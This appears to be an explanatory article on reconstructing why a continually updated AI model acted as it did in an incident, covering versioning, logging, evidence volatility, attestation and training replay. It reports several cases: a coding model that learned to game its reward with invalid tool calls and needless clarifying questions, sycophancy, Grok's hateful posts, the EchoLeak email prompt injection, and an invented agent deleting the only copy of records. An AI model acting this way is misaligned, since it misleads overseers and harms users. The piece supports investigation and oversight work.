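# Reconstructing why a continually updated AI model acted as it did after an incident

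## What changes in a model after release, and four meanings of "why"

In AI safety, an incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused, or nearly caused, harm or a serious breach of its instructions. Investigators have to establish what acted, what information it had and why it acted as it did. Unlike most air accident investigators, they are studying a machine that keeps changing. Developers retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, replace the documents it can look up and alter the software that runs it, so the model in service when an inquiry opens may not be the one that acted. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST, Turri (2026) listed data updates, retraining and even the response to an earlier incident among the points in a system's life where things go wrong.

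### From pretraining to a product

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. What the function computes depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers learned in training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and an investigator cannot find the reason for an action by reading them.

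Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stages for ChatGPT's models. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces its own responses, which are scored with a mix of reward signals (correctness, safety and whether users like the response), and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during this stage, including its reasoning, actions and reward.

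Training on a numerical reward can teach a model something that looks like a rule. Tab, a model made by the AI code editor company Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so training pushes the model to show nothing below that threshold. The threshold doesn't appear in readable form in the weights, so someone who wanted to know why Tab made no suggestion on a given occasion would need the definition of the reward.

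Different companies may carry out different stages. Cursor's larger coding model, Composer 2, began as Kimi K2.5, an open base model. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor continued the pretraining on code-rich data and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. A model's lineage is this chain of data, earlier models and processing steps, and a tendency in the finished product may come from a part of the chain that its maker never controlled.

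A deployed model also has a second layer, outside the weights, that is much easier to change. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's words. A retrieval store is a collection of documents; software fetches passages that seem relevant and inserts them into the input. In most products, memory works similarly, with software saving notes from past conversations and inserting them into later ones. All of this reaches the model as context, the text it is given at that moment, and leaves the weights unchanged. A user's correction can improve the model's next reply, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement vanishes once the correction is no longer in the context, unless further training writes it into the weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes that retrieved facts can still be edited and traced to their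 source, while facts in the weights are diffuse and, without special provision, hard to revoke. An investigator can find a retrieved passage in a log, if one was kept, but has no comparable place to look for something the model learned in training.

### Four kinds of continual updating

A continually updated model is one whose weights, or the software and data around them, change repeatedly while it is in use. This definition covers four different practices.

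The most familiar kind of change is periodic retraining. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT. Each involved new training after the pretraining stage, and often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. The April 2025 update made the model markedly sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. That update combined changes to the handling of user feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. So even when an update has a known date and a clear before and after, the date isn't enough to identify which change altered the model's behavior.

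Frequent training on user feedback is less common and much faster. The best documented case is Composer, which *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new checkpoint and, if the results are good, puts it into service. The cycle takes about five hours, and Cursor could release an improved Composer that often. At that pace, when an inquiry opened two weeks after an incident, the model in service would be about 67 checkpoints newer than the one that acted. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that by December 2026 SpaceX had renamed Cursor Grok Build and rebuilt its agent architecture, so the interval may since have changed.

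Updates come this quickly because the standard method for this kind of learning estimates how to improve a model from samples of that same model's behaviour. Once the weights change, the old samples come from a previous model, and the developer has to release the new one to get fresh samples. For Tab, rolling out a checkpoint and gathering the next batch of data takes one and a half to two hours, according to Jackson and colleagues.

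Live training can also teach a model behavior that nobody intended. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Since a discarded example could never bring a negative reward, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that they caught the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. If either habit had caused damage, the checkpoint responsible could have been out of service within hours.

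Changes to prompts, settings or retrieved documents can transform a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In July 2025 the Grok chatbot on the social network X produced a run of abusive posts, which its developers traced to an update in code upstream of the bot. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update had pulled in a set of obsolete instructions and was live for 16 hours. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a less serious case, in which users complained about the company's coding tool in spring 2026. One cause was a new line in the system prompt that capped the length of replies. It lowered two models' scores on one evaluation by 3% each, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days. Another was a bug that, in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier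 reasoning from the context. The model continued its task with less and less record of why it had taken the previous steps. A log of the user's messages alone would not have shown that this reasoning was missing.

The last component is the serving software, which sends each request to a machine, runs the model there and picks the tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults at this level. A routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context length. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change in load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third fault, in a compiler, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. It came and went with unrelated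 factors, such as whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

These practices also overlap in time. OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025, amended the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday started rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, a user could have used the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with an amended prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name "GPT-4o".

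### Four questions in one

"Why did it do that?" is ambiguous even when asked about an animal. The biologist Niko Tinbergen split the question into four, and Rahwan and colleagues applied his scheme to machines in 2019. *Concept 1*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes the four as questions about the mechanism that produces a behaviour, its development, its function (the consequences that make such machines more or less common) and its evolutionary history. The last two concern kinds of machine more than single events. An incident investigation needs finer distinctions within mechanism and development.

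A little notation helps. Let θ stand for the weights, *x* for everything in the context and *s* for the serving software and its settings. The model's action is then a draw from a probability distribution that depends on θ, *x* and *s*. Updates to the weights produce a series of versions, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Four separate questions follow:

- **Which version and input produced the action?** This asks for the particular θ, *x* and *s* at the moment of the incident.
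- **Which update introduced the disposition?** A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation, so it shows up as a probability across many inputs. The answer is the step in the series at which that probability rose.
- **Which data or rewards taught it?** An update has many ingredients. This asks which of them the disposition depended on, in the sense that the same update without them would not have produced it.
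- **What consideration drove the choice?** Somewhere in the context, or in what the model inferred from it, was something that tipped this decision. Change that alone and the action changes. The question makes no assumption about whether the model is conscious of anything.

The answers can differ for the same behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit, from GPT-5.1 onwards, of using metaphors about goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, set by a system prompt that asked for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the prompt was part of the input for most of them. But the prompt did not mention goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the training reward for the Nerdy style had favoured answers with creature words, and the habit had spread to responses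 without the prompt. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had it, yet used the words more than its predecessor did, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples of them. Someone who had explained the habit by the prompt alone would have been right about part of the cause, but would have wrongly expected the habit to end with the personality.

A harmful action raises the question of what consideration lay behind it, which a verbal tic hardly does. In an invented example, a property management firm uses an AI agent to keep its file server tidy, and the agent's developer releases a new checkpoint every day. On 14 June the agent permanently deletes a folder with the only copy of the tenants' repair records. Suppose the investigators have perfect records and unlimited time.

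| Question | True answer in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Which version and input produced the action? | The checkpoint of 14 June, after a warning that the disk was full and a retrieved office note asking staff to clear out old files |
| Which update introduced the disposition? | The update of 20 May. Earlier checkpoints asked before deleting anything; from that day on they mostly went ahead |
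| Which data or rewards taught it? | A reward that counted each question to the user as a small failure, applied to rollouts in which the files really were disposable |
| What consideration drove the choice? | The folder's name ended in "copy", from which the model inferred that the originals were somewhere else. Under any other name it would have left the folder alone |

All four answers are true, and each suggests a different repair. Deleting the office note protects only this firm. Going back to the checkpoint of 19 May removes the disposition, but only until the developer trains again with the same reward. Correcting the reward fixes the source but doesn't change the checkpoint now in service. The folder's name also matters because it distinguishes a mistake from something worse. If the model had knowingly destroyed the only copy to finish the task, the server's log would contain exactly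 the same entry.

### Records that hold other people's data

Answering any of these questions requires records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) advises investigators with full access to a system to secure the short-lived evidence from the running program first, and then the weights, checkpoints, training data, fine-tuning data and configuration. Much of this material contains information about people. In the invented case, the logged context contains tenants' names and complaints, and the rollouts behind the faulty reward came from other customers uninvolved in the deletion. The checkpoints may contain memorised passages from their training data. When a product learns from live use, as Composer does, its users' interactions are the training data, so a developer cannot discard the interactions and still keep the training data.

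Many of these people may ask the developer to erase their data, and some jurisdictions give them a legal right to this. Erasing all of it may destroy the only evidence of why the model caused harm, but keeping everything means holding private material indefinitely in case an investigator wants it. A milder form of this conflict slowed Anthropic's inquiry into the faults of August 2025. The company's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, including those they needed to reproduce the bugs. The company found the causes by other means, with the help of users who reported specific examples.

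## Establishing which system acted and what it was shown

An investigation starts by recovering what produced one particular output, namely the weights (θ), the full context (*x*), and the serving software with its settings (*s*). An investigator who reruns the wrong checkpoint, or the right one with a passage missing from its context, is studying a different system, and the mistake affects every later step. In the invented case of the deleted repair records, the file server's log would show which account removed a folder on 14 June, but not which checkpoint issued the command or what text was in its context.

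### What to pin down

A product's name does not reliably identify the version that was running, as the six days of changes to GPT-4o in April 2025 showed. Investigators need an identifier for the exact checkpoint and a record of the configuration, because the settings a product sends to the model also change how it works. For example, on 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool, Claude Code, from high to medium to cut long waits. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April. Investigators could not have explained the quality of an answer from those five weeks by examining the weights alone.

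Without the system prompt and the retrieved passages, an investigator cannot tell whether the model originated an action or followed an instruction in its context. Tool calls matter because an agent acts through them, by running a command or querying a database, and because the tool's reply becomes part of the context for the next step.

Sampling settings are easy to overlook. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, *T*. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula:

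P(*i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "ask" and "delete", and "ask" scores one point higher. The software picks "delete" 27% of the time at *T* = 1, but only about once in 22,000 tries at *T* = 0.1. An investigator who reran the agent at the lower setting, when it had originally run at the higher one, could easily conclude that it never deletes anything.

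Recording the temperature doesn't make the model's output repeatable. Other requests that the server processes in the same batch slightly alter the numbers the model computes, and successive requests may go to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the probabilities fluctuated around an average. So a single rerun that differs from the original proves little. Investigators need the original output and many reruns to compare with it.

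### How quickly the evidence disappears

In digital forensics, the order of volatility is the rule that investigators should collect the most short-lived evidence first. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt it to AI systems and rank nine kinds of evidence, starting with the most short-lived.

| Level | Evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
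| 1 | Memory of the AI chips, with the model's intermediate calculations | Later calculations overwrite it, sometimes within the same request |
| 2 | The assembled context: system prompt, user's words and retrieved passages | Usually vanishes with the request unless the serving software logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only a capture that is already running can catch it |
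| 4 | Ordinary memory of the server and the agent software | Standard forensic methods can copy it, but tools for interpreting it are immature |
| 5 | Serving logs | Easy to recover if someone switched logging on |
| 6 | The retrieval store | Survives, but changes as people add, remove or re-index documents |
| 7 | Records of the agent's actions, and its memory | Survive where the agent software saves them |
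| 8 | Checkpoints and weights | Stable for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data, pipeline and lineage | Most stable, but usually stay with the original developer |

An investigator who arrives after the incident can recover little from the top four levels. The assembled context is the most important loss because it is the *x* that the whole inquiry needs. It is also the easiest loss to prevent, because a server that logs the context moves it from level 2 to level 5, where legal logging duties apply. Repairing the retrieval store can also destroy evidence. If the property firm sensibly deletes the office note about clearing out old files, the store no longer contains what the agent read, so someone has to copy the store before repairing it.

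Logs don't last indefinitely either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If a firm discovered its missing folder on day 31, the developer might already have deleted its copy of the context.

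Continual updating also changes the order at the lower end of the ranking. Weight files are stable, but a developer that produces a checkpoint every five hours has to choose to keep each one. If it deletes replaced checkpoints, the one that acted could disappear before the logs do.

### Three levels of access

The conclusions an investigator can draw depend on what they have access to. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scheme, white-box access covers the weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced the model. The developer is the usual example of someone with this access. A company that builds a product on someone else's model typically has grey-box access, which covers the logs, prompts, retrieval store and tool records but not the base model's weights or training data. An outside regulator often starts with black-box access, which covers only inputs, outputs, timing and other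 behaviour visible from outside. Real cases may not fit these categories neatly, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an imaginary financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm, which has grey-box access, finds that a suspect entry in the retrieval store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured. It can therefore report what happened in the deployment with medium confidence. The developer traces the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data and reports high confidence. The regulator studies a surrogate model, built to approximate the original from its outputs, and shows that the harmful behaviour was systematic.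 Its confidence is low because it cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in the inputs.

The label "High" looks generous for the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and should count as indicators, not proof. Their ranking is more convincing than their labels, because each party can make fewer comparisons than the one above it. The developer can change the weights and the context separately to see which one matters, while the firm can change only the context. The regulator can change its own inputs, but cannot be sure what else is in the context or which model is answering.

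The developer usually holds the evidence that best explains a model's behavior, because it trains the model and because the weights and data are trade secrets that few developers hand over. Customers are close to the evidence that disappears fastest, but often have not recorded it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion between volatility and reachability. Outsiders have no standard procedure for requesting the developer's evidence. The developer may also be responsible for the harm, and Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find.

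### Proving which version ran

An investigator with a full transcript may still be unable to show which model produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", a time-stamped and externally verifiable link between a model's action and the version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions behind it.

Suppose a regulator tests the property firm's agent on 28 June, when its model is fourteen daily checkpoints newer than the one that deleted the folder. If the agent now asks before deleting, the developer may have fixed the fault, the regulator may have left something out of the context, or the original deletion may have been an unlikely output. If the agent still deletes, the tendency may have existed on 14 June or developed since. The service's version name can't establish whether the model is the same one if the provider can change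 the model and keep the name.

Providers do appear to make such changes. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token back. They tested whether the average log probabilities of the possible tokens had shifted by more than the usual noise. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If the changes were spread evenly, about one endpoint in fourteen would change each month. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

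The researchers had no independent record to check these results against, so they set a high threshold for flagging a change. When they asked providers about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory trials it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But it needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the output tokens and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints. Either method has to be running before the incident. The log-probability test shows only that something changed, because new weights and a software update can look alike.

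Positive proof needs the provider's cooperation. Most schemes use a digest, a short string computed from a file so that any change to the file changes the string. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes that the provider sign digests of the request and the output together, so that nobody can alter the transcript later without detection. Guan states that the signature doesn't prove which weights ran or that nobody added a hidden prompt.

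*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how an outsider can check that a model's weights are the expected ones without seeing them. The provider runs open-source server software inside a protected virtual machine, and the hardware certifies which code was loaded. That code computes a digest of the secret weights and adds it to the evidence. *PAL\*M* (2026) defines similar measurements for a single response and for a response that depends on earlier turns of a chat. Full attestation in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's sense would have to combine these elements and add the state of the retrieval store.

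If the developer has deleted a checkpoint, investigators can use its digest to identify the missing file but not to recover it.

### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues distinguish the information that belongs in every incident report from the information developers should keep in case an investigator asks for it. Each report would include the exact model and system version, links to any public documentation, runtime details that aren't sensitive, such as the temperature and random seed, and a redacted activity log. It would also list each tool the agent used, with the tool's version, what the agent can do with it and what it gives access to.

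The fuller record would stay with the developer or the company deploying the agent. It would contain the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions. For tools, Ezell and colleagues want the record to include what the agent attempted, what the tool returned, how the agent obtained access, and the tool's state before, during and after. A browser agent's screenshots, for instance, may not show whether someone agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

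They illustrate the stakes with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell from the public account whether the assistant failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or recognized the attacker's commands as malicious and followed them anyway. Its reasoning traces might help show which happened, and the two failures need different fixes.

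Developers should also keep a change log for each new model version. Ezell and colleagues want it to cover the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update, along with changes to scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools and inputs) and other components. Investigators could then see which changes might have caused an incident. But a log with one entry per model version would miss changes to the surrounding software between versions, such as those behind Anthropic's faults of August 2025.

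### Anthropic's three faults

The software that serves Claude runs on three kinds of chip and several cloud platforms. In its September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about poor answers to three overlapping faults in that software.

| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models and share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September, when Anthropic deployed a fix (30 days); the rollout to its own platforms and Google Cloud finished on 16 September | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock; on Google Cloud the share stayed below 0.0004% |
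| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September (8 days) | Sonnet 4 throughout, Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August; no share published |
| Compiler fault | From 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for some traffic to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share published |

More people noticed the problem than the percentages of requests suggest. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Routing was "sticky", so a user's next request was likely to go there too.

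The compiler fault shows why investigators should not rely on logged settings alone. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. The fault occurred because calculations at two levels of numerical precision could disagree about which token ranked highest. In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the code to remove the disagreement and took out the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. A log could have recorded the same temperature before and after this change, so an investigator would also have needed to know which software build was running.

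Anthropic was slow to diagnose the problem. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. Its benchmarks did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of a routine change in load balancing, and engineers did not immediately connect the two.

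Anthropic's privacy controls added to the delay, because its engineers had white-box access to the model but only limited access to the conversations it had been processing. The company doesn't estimate how many days this added, and the overlapping symptoms would have made the work difficult anyway. It promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the live system, and better tools for studying users' reports without weakening their privacy. It never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

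A similar difficulty arose with the bug that, from 26 March to 10 April 2026, kept deleting Claude Code's earlier reasoning. Two unrelated experiments, one running only inside Anthropic, made the bug hard for engineers to reproduce. The engineers were testing a slightly different system from the one customers used, and they took more than a week to confirm the cause.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

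xAI, which then developed Grok, reached its explanation within days, but outsiders could check much less of it. The company dated the faulty update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, and said it was live for 16 hours, or until about 3 p.m. the next day. During that time Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. xAI published no figure for the share of replies affected.

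xAI's engineers used ablation, removing parts of the input to see which ones the behaviour depended on. According to a statement quoted by Engadget, they identified three instructions in the obsolete set. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that these instructions together led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce any leanings already present in a thread, including hate speech.

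The statement, also quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That fairly describes what changed on 7 July, but the weights may still have played a part. Ablation finds the lines that mattered to this particular model, and another model might have refused to praise Hitler when given the same instructions.

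Outsiders had already suspected a different line, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) pointed to this line, added to Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, and the timing made it a reasonable guess. But on 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed such answers, according to *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* (The Decoder). This suggests that the company did not consider the line the main cause.

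The historian Angus Johnston rejected xAI's explanation altogether. He called it "easily falsified" and disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok into the posts, according to a report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. The best outside evidence that the prompts mattered is indirect. The Decoder describes a version of Grok for businesses that ran without xAI's editorial instructions and gave much more neutral answers to a set of political questions, but those questions did not recreate the threads of 8 July.

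Some of the black-box evidence was also disappearing. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reported on 9 July that xAI was removing "inappropriate" posts from X. There were good reasons to take them down, but they were outsiders' main record of what Grok had done.

xAI does publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where readers can follow each edit. Willison (2025) used this record to pick out a new line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. It serves as a public change log for one part of the context. But a history of prompt files covers only those files, and xAI traced the July posts to a change in code upstream of the bot.

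## Records that let a training run be retraced

Once investigators know which checkpoint acted, they can ask which update gave it the tendency and what went into that update. To answer either question, they may need to replay training, which means loading the model as it stood before a stretch of training and running that stretch again. In the invented case of the deleted repair records, the developer could load the model of 19 May and repeat the update of 20 May, first unchanged and then without the reward that counted questions to the user as failures. If the first run reproduces the overconfident agent and the second doesn't, the reward was responsible. But if the unchanged run doesn't reproduce the original model, a difference in the altered run may come from the reward or from something the developer failed to restore.

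### What to save

Resuming training exactly requires the full training state, which consists of the weights, the optimizer's stored values, the state of every random number generator, and the position in the data and the schedule. Developers usually train language models with an optimizer of the Adam family, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error) and one of their squares. Together these averages determine how far the weight moves at the next step, so two models with identical weights but different averages will change differently on the same batch. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving the averages out of a checkpoint can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

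The most complete public example of such records comes from OPEN-1B, a small language model that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens so that anyone could repeat any step. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain how they fixed the order of the data. One random generator picks the source of the next document (web pages, code, mathematics), and others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. All start from values fixed for the run. The software then joins the documents and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. To record its position in the data, it needs to save only the number of documents used from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the first generator and the unfinished window. An ordinary data loader would distribute the batches differently if the number of machines changed.

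| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Optimizer values | The first resumed steps differ in size and direction from the original ones |
| Exact data and their order | The same examples in another order give a different model |
| Preprocessing code, including filters and the tokenizer | The same documents turn into different tokens |
| Random seeds and generator states | Starting weights, shuffling and sampled text all change |
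| Learning-rate schedule, batch sizes and interventions | Steps have the wrong size, or the replay includes steps that the original skipped |
| Software versions, chip models and the division of work among chips | The arithmetic rounds differently |

Interventions are easy to forget. OPEN-1B's software skipped five steps whenever the gradient grew abnormally large, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. The last row of the table also covers more than it seems to. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, tells users to log the full resolved configuration, meaning every setting after the software has filled in its defaults.

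### Rollouts, rewards and graders

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training data as it trains. The developer therefore has to keep each rollout with its reward, the code of the task environment and the exact version of the grader. The grader may also change during the run. For tasks with no easily checked answer, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model that grades its own attempts while being trained to grade better. If DeepSeek kept only the final checkpoint, it could not recover the scores that an earlier one would have given.

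The record of each rollout also needs to identify the weights that produced it. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, explains that one program generates the rollouts while another computes the updates. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens even when their weights are identical, and a rollout may come from older weights than the ones being trained. The training method corrects for the resulting differences in probability, so replaying the run requires the original probabilities as well as the text.

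DeepSeek keeps two logs that an investigator would want, though it built them mainly to recover from interruptions. One saves every token of a rollout as the model generates it, so an interrupted rollout doesn't have to restart from scratch. Restarting would have taught the model to write shorter answers, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption. The other records, in order, every command the model ran in its test environment and every result, so DeepSeek can replay a session and trace each change to its origin.

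An altered replay is most trustworthy over a single update, because saved rollouts, unlike saved documents, depend on the model that produced them. Suppose the property firm's agent went through a hundred updates after 20 May, and the developer replays all of them with a corrected reward. After the first update, the corrected model would have behaved differently and produced different rollouts, which nobody recorded. The developer can generate new ones in a simulated environment, but when rollouts come from customers, as Composer's do, it cannot have those customers repeat the same interactions with the corrected model.

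### Records from other models

A model's lineage often includes other models. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each next token. DeepSeek made V4 this way from more than ten teachers, each trained separately in a field such as mathematics or programming. Repeating that stage would require the weights of every teacher. Explaining a habit that came from one of them would also require that teacher's data and rewards, so the developer needs the inventory above for each teacher.

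Usually nobody has recorded the full chain of sources behind a public dataset. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents trace 83 influential datasets used after pretraining back to their sources by reading documentation. The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links. Material passes along these links unnoticed. For example, Caco-1.3M contains 37.95% of the problems in the mathematics test Omni-Math, although its makers never added the test directly. The graph cannot include sources that the documentation doesn't mention.

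Reading the inherited data may not reveal what traits it passed on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it write only number sequences, and a student model trained on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, so it may matter less for models trained in other ways. Recording which model wrote each dataset is still worthwhile, because it takes very little effort and the text alone may give no hint of the trait.

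### Why identical runs diverge

Even with a perfect inventory, a second run can end with a different model because of rounding. Computers store the numbers used in training with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

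Training consists largely of very long sums, and an AI chip splits each one among many units that work at the same time. In some of the fastest routines, each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which units finish first. *DASH* (2026) traces differences between runs to this practice in the part of training that computes gradients for attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate tokens to one another. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two other causes. Spreading the work over a different number of chips changes where the sums are split. The software may also time several versions of a routine and use the fastest, which can differ from one run to the next.

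At first the two runs differ only in the last digits of some weights. Each step computes its gradients from the current weights, so the difference grows over thousands of steps. In reinforcement learning, a tiny difference can also change which token is chosen, and from then on the two rollouts are different texts. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that runs with the same configuration, differing only in effects this small, produce meaningfully different models, and that a retrained model can fail on individual examples it used to get right.

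Lower-precision number formats make the problem worse. When Rhyner and colleagues split an 8-billion-parameter model across four chips instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in a 4-bit format as in the usual 16-bit format.

An investigator can therefore conclude little from a single unchanged replay in which the harmful tendency does not appear. The tendency may depend on something missing from the records, or this training may produce it only some of the time. The developer could run the replay ten times and count how often the tendency returns, but that would cost ten times as much as one replay.

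### What determinism costs

The alternative is to force every sum into a fixed order. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where the same machine and setup always give the same result, from reproducibility, where different kinds of hardware give the same result to the last bit. Reproducibility is much harder because chips also differ in how they combine a multiplication with an addition, handle numbers very close to zero, and generate random numbers from the same seed.

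The reported slowdowns vary accordingly. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, a widely used training library, when the hardware and the division of work stay the same. Their own method gave identical results over 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and with different divisions of work, and it added between 11.8% and 60.5% to the time of a training step in their larger tests. OPEN-1B's software, which also runs on ordinary processors and Apple's chips, took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as a well-optimised standard version.

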